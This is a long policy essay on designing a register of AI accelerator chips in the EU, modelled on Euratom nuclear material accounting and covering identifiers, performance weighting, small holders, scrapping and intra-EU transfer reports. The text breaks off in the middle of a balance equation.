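# Tracking AI chips that move between EU member states

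## What the single market removes and what Euratom puts in its place

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models, which are mostly huge numbers of multiplications, many done at once. The best-known type is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), which developed from the chips that draw images in video games. A common AI server holds eight GPUs. A company that trains a leading model runs many thousands of accelerators together, usually in purpose-built buildings, but the hardware is portable. A server fits on a pallet, and a lorry can carry dozens of servers.

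Governments have several reasons to want to know where accelerators are. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, and a buyer can defeat those controls by quietly sending chips on. Some researchers would like states to be able to check one another's AI development under a future agreement, and chips are easier to count than software or data. The EU also worries about supply. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposed semiconductor law, puts the EU's share of world semiconductor production below 10% in its memorandum. It also describes the EU as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips.

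That dependence makes one part of the record-keeping easier. Nearly every accelerator in the EU was imported, so someone had to declare it at the border of the EU customs territory. After that, customs records don't show where it goes within the EU.

### The last customs record

A trader or its agent lodges a customs declaration with the customs authority when goods enter or leave the customs territory. The declaration names the parties, classifies the goods under a numerical commodity code, and gives their quantity or weight, value, origin, and countries of dispatch and destination. Officials use it to charge duty and import VAT and to enforce bans and licences. Even at the outer border, it is an imperfect record of accelerators, because commodity codes cover broad classes of computer equipment and importers do not normally have to list serial numbers. An official may learn that forty servers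 arrived without learning that they contained 320 accelerators of a particular model.

Suppose a consignment of AI servers from Taiwan lands at Rotterdam. The importer declares it for "free circulation" and pays what is due. The servers are then Union goods, with the same legal standing as goods made in the EU, and can move around the EU without customs formalities. When the owner sends one server to Warsaw, the lorry crosses the Dutch–German and German–Polish borders without anyone filing a declaration, so no customs authority in the three countries learns of the trip.

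A sale between member states still produces an invoice, a consignment note, and the VAT and trade-statistics returns that businesses file. But those returns record values and classes of goods, so nobody could use them to find a particular machine. The importer could also have moved the servers to Poland under customs transit and made the single declaration there, but the next journey within the EU would still produce none. The EU's dual-use rules, which license trade in goods with both civil and military uses, also apply mainly at the outer border.

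An internal transfer, meaning any movement between two places in the EU, leaves no official record of the chip, whether it goes from Rotterdam to Warsaw or only to Utrecht. Transfers of nuclear material within the same customs territory are recorded.

### Two chapters of one treaty

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is legally separate from the EU but has the same 27 member states and the same Commission. Six governments signed its founding treaty in Rome in March 1957, on the same day as the treaty that created the European Economic Community. Two chapters of the Euratom treaty are relevant to tracking chips.

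Chapter 9 of the Euratom Treaty, on the nuclear common market, covers goods listed in an annex, including uranium ores, enriched uranium and plutonium. Article 93 required member states to abolish customs duties and quantitative restrictions on trade in these goods between themselves by the start of 1959, one year after the treaty took effect. Ordinary goods did not become duty-free between member states until the customs union of 1968.

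Chapter 7 makes the Commission responsible for safeguards on the same materials. Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and other measures that authorities use to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. According to the European Commission's (2025) summary of Article 77, the Commission must ensure that civil nuclear materials are not diverted from their intended uses and that the Community keeps the safeguards commitments in its international agreements. The Commission must also require operators to keep and produce records that allow it to account for the material, including during transport (Article 79). Article 81 provides for inspectors.

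The treaty's drafters designed free movement and central accounting as parts of one settlement, and the accounting never depended on a border post. This doesn't show that they wrote chapter 7 as a substitute for customs paperwork. Border formalities inside the Community outlasted the duties by decades and ended only with the single market in 1993. Governments in 1957 feared the bomb, and would have wanted accounts of plutonium with or without a common market. The link to trade has also stayed explicit. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which sets the current reporting rules, cites "the development of trade in these materials" in its recitals as one reason why safeguards have to work well.

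The regulation has applied since July 2025, when it replaced a 2005 version. Its duties fall on any person or undertaking that sets up or operates an installation for nuclear material. These operators, rather than national governments, keep the accounts and report electronically to the Commission. This is probably the arrangement's most useful feature for a chip register, because the basic accounts don't depend on national borders.

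The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which is separate from Euratom, verifies that states keep their promises not to turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The Community and the member states without nuclear weapons are parties to an agreement with the IAEA that has been in force since 1977. France, the EU's only nuclear-weapon state, has a separate agreement with the Community and the IAEA, in force since 1981. The IAEA draws its own conclusions from the accounts and inspections.

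### How the accounts work

Nuclear accounting starts by defining material balance areas, each of which may be a whole plant or part of one. The boundaries must be drawn so that somebody can determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer into or out of the area and can, when necessary, follow set procedures to determine the stock inside it.

Each area has a physical inventory and a book inventory. The physical inventory is the material the operator finds on hand at a given time, either by measuring it or by estimating it from measurements. The book inventory is the most recent physical inventory, adjusted for every change since. The difference between the two is called "material unaccounted for".

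Take an invented fuel plant that holds low-enriched uranium:

| Entry | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory, 1 January | 1,000.0 |
| Receipts during the year | +400.0 |
| Shipments during the year | −350.0 |
| Book inventory, 31 December | 1,050.0 |
| Physical inventory, 31 December | 1,048.5 |
| Material unaccounted for | −1.5 |

(Euratom subtracts the book figure from the physical one, so a shortfall comes out negative. The IAEA subtracts the other way round, which can confuse anyone who reads both sets of accounts.)

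Errors in weighing and sampling, powder left in pipes and filters, or a clerk's typing mistake could explain the missing 1.5 kg, so it does not prove theft. Inspectors must judge whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain, which depends on how well the plant measures. The accounting rules therefore define key measurement points, the places where material appears in measurable form, such as the entrances and exits of the area.

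Some nuclear material comes in countable units rather than as powder. The European Commission defines an "item" as an identifiable unit, such as a fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that goes into a reactor. Operators count assemblies, and the count should match the records exactly. Accelerators are much closer to fuel assemblies than to powder, so if eight chips were missing from a book inventory of 10,000, weighing error would not explain it. A chip account should therefore be able to meet a stricter standard than the plant in the table, at least for the number of units present.

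Suppose the plant's 350 kg went to a single customer in another member state, and the customer weighed the delivery at 349.6 kg. The 0.4 kg is a shipper/receiver difference, which the rules define as the gap between what the shipping area stated and what the receiving area measured. It shows up only because both parties measured the consignment and both figures were recorded. With one report per movement, a consignment that lost material in transit would look normal.

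The scheme also grades material by importance, using a unit called the effective kilogram. For plutonium, this equals the actual weight. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. If the uranium in the table has an enrichment of 4%, the book inventory of 1,050 kg comes to 1,050 × 0.04², or 1.68 effective kilograms. For depleted uranium at 0.5% or below, one effective kilogram is 20 tonnes. Places that hold one effective kilogram or less are classed separately as "locations outside facilities", and the Commission presents lighter treatment of small holders as one of the main aims of the 2025 revision.

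A material balance can reveal that recorded material has gone missing, but it cannot detect material that was never recorded. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where a secret weapons programme ran alongside correctly declared material until the 1991 Gulf War. The Additional Protocol, which has supplemented the Community's IAEA agreement since 2004, gives inspectors wider information and access to look for undeclared activity. Similarly, even perfect records of transfers between member states would miss an accelerator that nobody registered when it arrived in the EU.

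### What the EU collects today

The EU appears to have no register of AI accelerators, and nobody appears to have published a proposal for one. The closest measure in force is an energy-efficiency scheme.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW to report once a year to a European database. They report the site's name, owner, operator, type, municipality, IT power demand, energy and water use, storage capacity and data traffic. They also report server capacity as a score on SERT, a benchmark that tests general-purpose processors, memory and storage. One way operators may obtain the score is by looking up the part number of the server's central processor. The report has no field for the number or models of accelerators.

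A recent eight-accelerator server draws about 10 kW, so a site could run nearly 400 accelerators and stay below the reporting threshold.

A harder problem with building on this database is that data centre operators file the reports, even when their customers own the servers. In a colocation data centre, the operator rents out space, power and cooling, and customers install their own servers. The operator may collect the figures from them through an anonymous internal mechanism. Anonymity is sensible for energy statistics, but the main purpose of a chip register would be to identify which company is responsible for which chips. The database also has no equivalent of receipts and shipments. Operators report their server capacity as of 31 December, so if a rack of servers moved between sites in March, a reader could not reconstruct the move from the two annual entries.

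The Commission can see every entry, and each member state can see the entries for its own territory. Both must keep site-level data confidential, so the public sees only national and EU totals. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, a summary of a Commission technical report from June 2025, puts participation at about 770 facilities, roughly 36% of those eligible. The legal duty to report therefore fell far short of producing a full list of sites, let alone of their contents, though this was an early round and the share may well have risen since.

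The Commission plans to build an A-to-G sustainability label on the same database, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the July 2026 draft exempts data centres that support defence and civil protection. The draft also commits the Commission to a review by the end of 2028, which may consider performance indicators for IT equipment and partial auditing of the reported data. Both would bring the database slightly closer to an equipment record, but neither is a count of chips. Under the AI Act, developers notify the Commission about models trained with very large amounts of computation, not about hardware.

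### The two proposals of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that touch on computing hardware. One of them, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), aims to triple EU data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Under Article 15 the Commission would identify and monitor the compute capacity available in the Union, the demand for data-centre capacity and the gap between them. The article does not require operators to report anything, so the figures would presumably come from the existing database, national authorities and market research. The proposal includes a public register, but only of cloud services that have met the EU's sovereignty criteria. It deals with accelerators mainly by encouraging the use of those designed or made in the EU, which can help a data-centre project qualify for "strategic" status.

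Chips Act 2.0 goes further into supply chains. The Commission's own evaluation of the existing Chips Act found that the EU has too little insight into semiconductor supply chains to prepare properly for a crisis, and that data collection remains fragmented. The proposed remedy has several layers, and the degree of compulsion rises with the emergency:

- In normal times the Commission would map the sector from public and commercial data, with voluntary requests to companies where that falls short. Companies could also join a supply-chain platform, which would give them aggregated findings that nobody can trace to a single firm.
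- Once there is a risk of serious disruption, the Commission could send requests for information to the platform, or to individual companies outside it. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers could face penalties.
- In a formally declared crisis the Commission could question any company in the supply chain about its production capabilities, capacities and current disruptions, with fines for false or late answers.

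(The European Commission's memorandum is not quite consistent about the middle layer. One passage confines information requests to a declared crisis, while Article 38 plainly allows them earlier.)

Public buyers in critical sectors could also ask bidders to declare where the semiconductors in their equipment come from. This is the closest either proposal comes to tracking particular machines, and the declaration covers only the chips' origin. A city that bought servers under such a contract would know who had supplied the chips, but it would have no duty to tell anyone if it later sold the servers to a firm in another member state.

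All of this is meant to help officials anticipate shortages by showing whether enough chips will arrive and which factory might fail. A register of accelerators, meant to account for chips, would begin with those that have already arrived and been plugged in. The cost estimates still give a rough sense of scale. The Commission expects a request for information to take a large firm up to ten person-days, or about €2,783, and sets aside around €70 million to support the platform.

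Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (18 November 2026) classes that act as legislation in progress, and the Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) also describes that act as a proposal. The law firm Arthur Cox expects adoption in 2027 to 2028 at the earliest, and possibly later if the politics prove difficult. Until then, Parliament and the national governments in the Council can amend both texts, including the articles on monitoring.

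## What the register would count: chips, holders and places

Anyone setting up a register of accelerators has to decide what counts as one entry, who is responsible for it and where it should be. These choices come before any rule about movements and largely determine which movements the register could detect. Researchers have designed registers for the United States and for the world, but apparently not for the EU. Euratom's rules cover the same questions in detail for uranium.

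### What others have proposed to record

The proposals from before 2025 were mostly for lists of owners. Flaherty's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips* reported on a study by 19 researchers, co-led by three Cambridge institutes, which suggested an audited international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Each chip could have a unique identifier. The researchers conceded that this might create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

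Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined a US register in which manufacturers would register new chips and owners would report transfers. The group expected registration to be easy, because two or three American companies sold nearly all high-end chips. It expected transfer reporting to be hard, because Washington would have to make foreign companies report when they sell chips to one another. In the EU, registration by manufacturers would be the harder part, because the EU has authority over every company that holds accelerators on its territory but much less over the American firms that design them. An EU register would therefore probably begin with the importer.

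*OHGOOD*, named after its proposed "Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database", is the most detailed of these early designs. A non-profit body would record new chips, sales, rentals and destruction, and publish everything by default. That default would be hard to reconcile with current EU practice, since the Commission keeps even the energy figures of individual data centres confidential.

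Proposals since 2025 pay more attention to location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners or data-centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, with an update required for each sale. It rates this as feasible in under a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also record each chip's declared purpose and start the record at the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is closer to the Cambridge idea of unique identifiers and reported transfers.

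*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of fields for a register. Its draft treaty to halt work on AI far more capable than humans would require each state to register the location, type and quantity of the chips in its larger clusters, the network links between them, and serial numbers "where available". States would update the register at least every 90 days.

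The proposed Chip Security Act would let the US Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip exported from the United States, including its current location and end-user, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill was likely to include the measure. If it passes, American officials could know more about accelerators in an EU city such as Warsaw than any European authority does.

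Most of these designs resemble a land registry more than a nuclear material account. They would show who holds each chip today, but in an account, the opening stock plus arrivals minus departures should also equal the current stock.

### Which object is one entry

An accelerator reaches its owner inside several layers of hardware. The chip is a package of one or more pieces of silicon sealed into a single component, usually with memory alongside. The manufacturer solders the package to a board. In a typical eight-accelerator server, eight of these boards sit on a larger baseboard, inside a metal chassis that slides into a rack. The register could count any of these layers, so a rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system could be one entry or 72.

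Nvidia's data-centre boards already carry most of the numbers that a register would need. Arch Linux's *nvidia-smi*, a copy of the manual for Nvidia's GPU monitoring tool, lists a serial number that matches the one printed on the board. It also lists a separate identifier for the GPU itself, the UUID, which matches no physical label. The manual describes both as globally unique and immutable. On some systems the tool also reports the chassis serial number and slot, so one query can place a GPU within a rack. NVIDIA's *Locating GPU Serial Number* (2023) shows that the baseboard has its own serial number, and that an administrator can read the serial numbers of the installed GPUs remotely. (The tool also numbers the GPUs in a server from zero upwards, but NVIDIA warns that the order can change.)

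The printed number is easier to read in a warehouse, because reading the UUID requires a running machine with the right software. In a working data centre, software can easily retrieve the UUID, while reading labels may mean switching off servers and pulling them out. A sensible register entry would pair the two numbers, preferably from the manufacturer's records.

Gaming cards may be harder to identify by serial number. A participant in *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, looked through published outputs and found that the tool seemed never to report a serial number for them. This is one user's impression, but if it is right, a register covering consumer cards would need other identifiers.

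Anyone can copy a label, and a dishonest owner can alter the software that reports a serial number. A cryptographic identity is harder to fake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, has secret keys fused into it at manufacture. An authority could send the chip a fresh random number to sign, and a counterfeit without the key could not produce a valid signature. A physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a fingerprint from tiny manufacturing variations, could also identify a chip, but it needs more research. Ansari sees a substantial gap between today's commercial security and the security needed to withstand a government with the chip in its laboratory. *OHGOOD* still recommends starting with ordinary serial numbers, which seems right because the register's holders would mostly be companies with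 little reason to forge anything.

To see why the unit matters, suppose a technician replaces a failed board in an eight-accelerator server. Suppose also that the owner of a server with eight plug-in cards moves four of them to a new chassis in a different rack.

| Unit of account | After the failed board is replaced | After the other server is split |
|---|---|---|
| Package | One accelerator out, one in | Same eight accelerators, four with a new chassis number |
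| Board | One out, one in, but the link breaks if a workshop moves the package to another board | Same eight boards, four with a new chassis number |
| Server | No change, so the failed accelerator drops out of sight | Two servers, with the old one still listed as holding eight until someone corrects it |
| Rack | No change | No change at the old rack, although four accelerators have left |

Counting servers would hide both events, although servers are the unit that businesses buy, ship and insure. The package is the safest unit to count, with the board's serial number recorded as a detail that can change.

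Euratom's system can also record the larger object. Operators report material in batches, each of which may contain many items. When an operator regroups material, it reports a "rebatching", which moves a quantity from one named batch to another without changing the total. The register could treat a server as a batch and its accelerators as the items. Splitting the eight-card server would then produce one rebatching entry for four accelerators.

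A register would also need counting rules. Counting each package as one chip would avoid double-counting Nvidia's B200, which contains two pieces of silicon in one package that software treats as a single GPU. It would also keep the count the same when software divides one GPU into several smaller virtual devices for different users.

The main difference from uranium powder is that accelerators are discrete and identifiable. The European Commission has reporting codes for nuclear material that cover new measurements, shipper/receiver differences and even rounding. A chip register needs no such allowances, and if an accelerator is missing, the identifiers show which one. But a simple count would not detect a substitution. If a dealer replaces a new accelerator in a set of eight with an older one, the count will still be eight.

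### Giving accelerators a weight

A chip count treats old and new accelerators as equal. Euratom faces a similar problem with uranium, because a kilogram of reactor fuel is much less useful to a bomb-maker than a kilogram of highly enriched metal. It adjusts for this with a unit called the effective kilogram. Plutonium counts at full weight, and the weight of uranium enriched to 1% or more is multiplied by the square of its enrichment. Less useful material gets a small fixed multiplier, which is 0.0001 for uranium between 0.5% and 1%, and 0.00005 for thorium and for uranium at 0.5% or below.

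Enrichment is the share of the uranium that is fissile, usually the isotope uranium-235. Multiplying weight by enrichment gives the weight of uranium-235, and multiplying by enrichment again makes more concentrated material count for more. Forty kilograms of uranium-235 in a tonne of 4% fuel comes to 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms. The same forty kilograms in 44.4 kg of 90% metal, which needs far less further processing to become a weapon, comes to 36.

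For chips, the obvious counterpart is processing performance. Scher and colleagues use total processing performance, or TPP, a measure also found in US export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that a chip can perform without skipping zeros. Each operation combines a multiplication and an addition, hence the factor of two. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Counting multiplications and additions separately, an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16, or 15,824. Scher and colleagues call this one H100-equivalent. Nvidia rates the newer B200 at about 2,250 trillion operations per second on the same basis.

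| Model | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.00 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 2.28 |

A hypothetical account with 64 H100s and 24 B200s would hold 88 accelerators with a combined weight of about 118.6 H100-equivalents. If the holder exchanged 16 of the H100s for seven B200s, the weight would hardly change, but the count would fall by nine. A register therefore needs the count to show whether any chips are missing and the weight to show how much computing power is involved.

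There is no obvious reason to copy the squaring of chip speed. Sixteen chips can do roughly the work of eight that are twice as fast if the network between them is good enough. Squaring would make one B200 count as 5.2 H100s, and nothing about how developers train models supports that figure.

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) works best when a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length of its numbers is halved. Some chips have extra circuits for very short number formats, so the rules would have to specify which format counts. TPP also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Scher and colleagues add a separate memory limit of 1,280 GB, equal to the memory of sixteen H100s. Ten H200s would exceed that limit, although they count as only ten H100s by TPP.

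Unlike uranium's, the weights would also go out of date, because better training methods let developers do more with the same hardware and an accelerator that was scarce in 2022 may be ordinary a few years later. Someone would have to revise the thresholds regularly, and *OHGOOD* suggests eventually dropping older generations from the register.

### Places and the people who answer for them

For chips, the equivalent of a material balance area would be an account area, which is a place with a defined boundary and separate accounts for its stock of accelerators. The holder is the company or body responsible for those accelerators. Euratom's test is whether someone can establish what crosses the boundary and what is inside, and this test works well for chips too.

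Accelerators are easy to count in a data centre that one company owns and uses. They arrive through a loading bay, usually stay for years, and show up in software queries. The register would most likely miss something mundane, such as spare boards in a cupboard, which queries can't find because the boards aren't plugged in.

Colocation is more awkward because the building's operator controls access while its customers own the servers. Euratom's questionnaires record both the owner and the operator of an installation, but the operator has the reporting duties. A chip register might work better if each customer's locked cage were a separate account area, with the customer as the holder. The building's operator could confirm what went in and out. This would create many more accounts, but the reporting duty would fall on the company that knows what is in its servers.

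*OHGOOD* would record who rents each chip through the cloud, normally within seven days, because the renter decides what the chip does. An account modelled on Euratom's would not record rentals, since the chip has not moved and the same company is still responsible for it. Recording hourly rentals would overwhelm a register meant to track hardware, so it makes sense to leave them to separate rules on cloud customers.

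Stock in a distributor's warehouse may change every few days. The accelerators are switched off inside servers, packed in sealed cartons that buyers expect to receive unopened. The distributor can count cartons and scan labels, but until someone installs the servers, its record of the chips inside depends on the manufacturer's packing list.

A repair depot has a smaller stock, but it is harder to track. The depot holds boards from many customers, and some of the boards are in pieces. Under many service contracts, a customer who sends in a failed board gets a different, refurbished one back. The depot may also move a working package to a new board, which changes the printed serial number. It would have to record which package was on which board and when, much as Euratom's rebatching entries keep the name of the previous batch.

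Some businesses handle goods without needing an account. Under the European Commission's rules, a carrier may accept or hand over nuclear material only against a signed and dated receipt, and must keep the record for at least five years. A broker who arranges a sale must keep the names, quantities, origin and destination for at least five years after the contract expires. Similar rules would suit the chip trade, with haulage firms keeping receipts and dealers who never take delivery keeping sales records.

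The Commission also sets rules for each larger nuclear installation, such as the boundaries of its areas and the frequency of stocktaking, after consulting the operator. Operators describe a new installation at least 200 days before its first delivery of material. That notice period might be tolerable for a large data centre, which takes longer to build, but not for a distributor renting extra warehouse space before Christmas. Euratom has separate questionnaires for reactors, stores and laboratories, and a chip register could likewise use a much shorter form for simple sites.

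An EU chip register would need an opening inventory. When a country joins the EU, its nuclear operators have 30 days to send the Commission an initial book inventory. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to find and list their larger chip clusters. The opening inventory would probably be the register's weakest part, because many accelerators are already in use, some have had several owners, and there is no earlier balance to check it against.

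### Small holders

Hospitals, universities and small firms also use nuclear material, often in gram quantities. Euratom includes them in its accounts but reduces their paperwork in two ways.

A "national location outside facilities" groups small holders within one member state. A national authority asks the Commission to set it up, supervises the holders and sends in their reports. Each holder still counts its own stock, and the listing must show who holds what. The group may not hold more than one effective kilogram in total.

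Small holders in the "catch-all" area report directly to the Commission, not through a national authority, and use simplified forms. Each holder adds up its stock as percentages of fixed limits, which include 5 g each for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 1 kg for low-enriched uranium and 100 kg for natural uranium. A laboratory with 2 g of plutonium and 300 g of low-enriched uranium is at 40% plus 30%, or 70%. A holder whose total exceeds 100% must notify the Commission immediately. Otherwise, it sends one report a year, plus another for any month in which its stock changes.

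For example, a chip version could set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. A university with eight H100s and two B200s would be at about 78% of that limit, with 50% from the H100s and about 28% from the B200s. It would file a short annual list and report changes as they happened.

The catch-all model looks better suited to chips. Copying the national scheme's group limit would make little sense, because two ordinary eight-GPU servers could use up a whole country's allowance. National groups would also bring internal borders back into the system, since an accelerator sold by a small firm in Ghent to one in Lille would move from one authority's records to another's.

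Most chip proposals would not cover small holders. Scher and colleagues would require registration only above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much hardware. Sixteen H100s would also need about two years to reach the amount of training that the draft treaty prohibits. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a lower threshold in some respects, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

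Those reasons depend on the treaty's purpose, which is to stop very large training runs. The same threshold would leave a serious gap in a register meant to detect smuggling. A hundred companies with 16 H100s each could hold 1,600 chips, worth roughly $50 million, without appearing in it. Scher and colleagues forbid holders to combine exempt stocks or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, but an authority with no record of those stocks would struggle to notice. The threshold also looks odd when applied to newer hardware, because one eight-GPU B200 server, at about 18.2 H100-equivalents, would have to be registered while two eight-GPU H100 servers would be exempt.

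The data-centre registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have a much higher threshold, about 1 MW or roughly 1,000 H100s. It would operate alongside the chip registry and could include buildings that have no AI chips but might later be converted to house them. Used alone, it would miss most small and medium-sized holders.

*OHGOOD* proposes a compromise in which the register would record a sale to a low-risk buyer, keep a reference such as the retailer's order number, and then stop following the chip. A larger company that later bought the chip would have to enter it again. This protects the privacy of people who buy a graphics card for games, but the chip could change hands several times without being tracked before it is re-entered.

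### Scrapping

Nuclear material does not leave Euratom's accounts just because its owner has no more use for it. Operators can move waste containing material that they cannot recover for now, but can still retrieve from storage, into a separate "retained waste" category with its own records. They must return it to the main inventory before processing or shipping it. Operators normally have to send the Commission a reasoned request to end safeguards on material that is too dilute or too firmly embedded in a product to recover. An accidental loss has its own code and requires a special report.

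Scher and colleagues are stricter about chips. They would count a broken, surplus or obsolete chip as functional until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction. Inspectors would oversee the destruction, and owners could not salvage or resell parts without permission. This is because a "dead" accelerator may need only a new board or power component, and an owner could easily remove a working one from the records by falsely reporting that it had failed.

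For an ordinary EU register, supervising every destruction would be expensive, and banning the reuse of parts would be wasteful. A lighter arrangement could follow Euratom's waste categories. A failed accelerator would stay on the register and count in full, marked as out of use, until a recycler destroyed the chip package and reported its identifier. Removing the cooler or scrapping the server would not change the accelerator's entry.

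The recycler would need an account too. *OHGOOD* predicts that most owners will sell old chips when they upgrade and that only very security-conscious ones will destroy them, so a consignment labelled as scrap could contain many working accelerators. The register would need to code theft and loss separately from destruction, since a stolen accelerator still exists and may turn up in someone else's inventory.

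## How a transfer between two member states is recorded

When a holder in the Netherlands sends accelerators to a holder in Poland, the sender's account should fall by the same amount as the receiver's rises. When nuclear material moves between operators in the EU, each operator reports its side of the transfer to the European Commission, which can then compare the two reports. Apart from some special treatment for France, the procedure is the same whether or not the material crosses a national border.

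### One shipment, two reports

Suppose the invented fuel plant that shipped 350 kg of uranium, enriched to 4%, is in the Netherlands, and the customer who weighed the delivery at 349.6 kg is in Spain. The uranium leaves on 10 June and arrives on 12 June.

The plant enters the shipment in its inventory change report, the periodic list of every receipt, shipment and other change to its stock. The customer enters the receipt in its own report. The European Commission's format has 47 fields, most of which stay blank on any one line. These are the important ones here, with invented area codes and an invented batch name:

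| Field | Dutch plant | Spanish customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting area | NLA1 | ESB1 |
| Type of change | SD (shipment) | RD (receipt) |
| Other area | ESB1 | NLA1 |
| Batch | FUEL-27 | FUEL-27 |
| Date of change | 10 June | 12 June |
| Uranium | 350,000 g | 350,000 g |
| Uranium-235 | 14,000 g | 14,000 g |
| Basis of the weight | Measured here | Measured in another area |

The customer must repeat the plant's batch name, even if it plans to rename the batch later. The plant must give the customer the information needed to complete the receipt line.

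The customer has also copied the plant's weight, although its own scales showed 400 g less. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) recommends this, based on a meeting of officials from Euratom, the IAEA, the United States, Canada and Japan. Software can easily pair two lines with identical weights. The customer then adds a separate line, coded DI for shipper/receiver difference, to subtract the 400 g from its account.

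SD means a shipment to a material balance area "within the European Union", and RD means a receipt from one. A consignment from Amsterdam to Rotterdam therefore gets the same code as one from Amsterdam to Madrid. Exports to third countries and imports from them have their own codes, SF and RF.

If the plant doesn't know its customer's area code, it enters F for an area in France or W for one in any other member state, and adds the customer's name and address as a comment. France has its own letter because it has nuclear weapons, and larger shipments to and from France also need advance notification. Rotterdam and Madrid would both be W, but the Commission issues the area codes and knows where each area is, so it can still work out a Dutch or a Spanish total.

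Under Article 79 of the Euratom treaty, operators must also tell their national authorities what they report to the Commission. The Dutch authorities therefore learn of the shipment and the Spanish authorities learn of the receipt, but only the Commission is sure to have both reports.

### Deadlines, forms and corrections

Inventory change reports are normally due within 15 days of the end of the month, so both reports on the June transfer must arrive by 15 July. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2005), which gives operators non-binding guidelines, explains that these are calendar days. An operator with no changes still sends a report repeating the previous closing balance, so that the Commission can tell a month without changes from a missing report. Sites with few changes can get permission to report quarterly or yearly.

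The new format applies only from 16 October 2028, although most of the regulation is already in force. Until then, operators use the forms annexed to the 2005 regulation. The difference is small for a transfer between member states, because the old forms also use SD and RD and name the other area, and the monthly deadline is the same. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) lists only one change to the article on inventory change reports, an updated definition of "operator". According to a note on the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)*, new Commission guidelines will follow "in due course".

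Operators correct a mistake by adding lines to a later report. Code D deletes the wrong line, A adds its replacement, and L adds a line that the operator forgot. Each correction gives the number of the report it refers to, so the Commission can see the original entry, the new one and the dates of both. In one example from the European Commission's guidelines, an operator increases the recorded amount of depleted uranium in a shipment from 3,181.792 kg to 3,205.768 kg four weeks after the shipment. A chip register could use the same method. If a Dutch clerk named the wrong Polish warehouse, the mistake would remain on file after it was corrected, and an auditor could notice if one company's shipments needed unusually many corrections.

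Each line also carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which shows whether the line was garbled in transmission. The guidelines call this a digital signature, but that overstates the protection it gives, because they also publish the algorithm and anyone who altered a line could calculate a matching checksum.

### While the goods are on the road

From 10 to 12 June the uranium is in neither the plant's account nor the customer's, because the plant has booked it out and the customer has not yet booked it in. The haulier has a receipt but no account.

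The rule on signed receipts also covers firms that store nuclear material temporarily during transport. Each receipt names both parties and gives the material's quantity, category, form and composition. If those details would create a security risk, a consignment number can replace them, provided the shipper and receiver can trace it in their own records. Carriers can also use freight documents they already keep, if these contain the same information. For accelerators, an ordinary consignment note might therefore be enough if it included a number linking it to a list of serial numbers that the sender and receiver hold.

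The companies keep the receipts and brokers keep records of their contracts, and no authority sees either unless it asks. A broker's records could be valuable in an investigation because they come from neither the sender nor the receiver. If a sender reported a shipment to Warsaw but the broker's contract gave a destination outside the EU, the discrepancy would need explaining.

Theft is also most likely during transport. The IAEA counted 730 thefts and attempted thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material between 1993 and 2025 (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). Over the past decade, nearly 70% of thefts occurred during authorised transport.

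Under Article 17, an operator who believes that material has been lost, or might have been, must send the Commission a special report as soon as it becomes aware of this, rather than wait for the monthly report. This duty explicitly covers losses on the way to or from an installation. Article 25 also requires operators to report considerable delays, but only for transfers that need advance notification. A Dutch shipment to Spain that is only late therefore requires no special report until someone suspects a loss. A chip register could easily close this gap by requiring a report of any long delay.

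### The balance, with a term for transit

Written as equations, the balance for one account area is:

B = P₀ + R − S + C

M = P₁ − B

P₀ and P₁ are the physical inventories at the start and end of the period. R is everything received from other areas in the EU, S is everything shipped to them, and C is the net effect of all other changes, such as imports, exports and destruction. B is the book inventory, and M is what Euratom calls material unaccounted for. In a chip account, M = −8 would mean that eight accelerators were missing. Operators must count their stock every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts, and report the result within 30 days.

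This works for one area, but adding up all the areas gives too low a figure whenever goods are on the road. The total needs one more term:

N = ΣB + T

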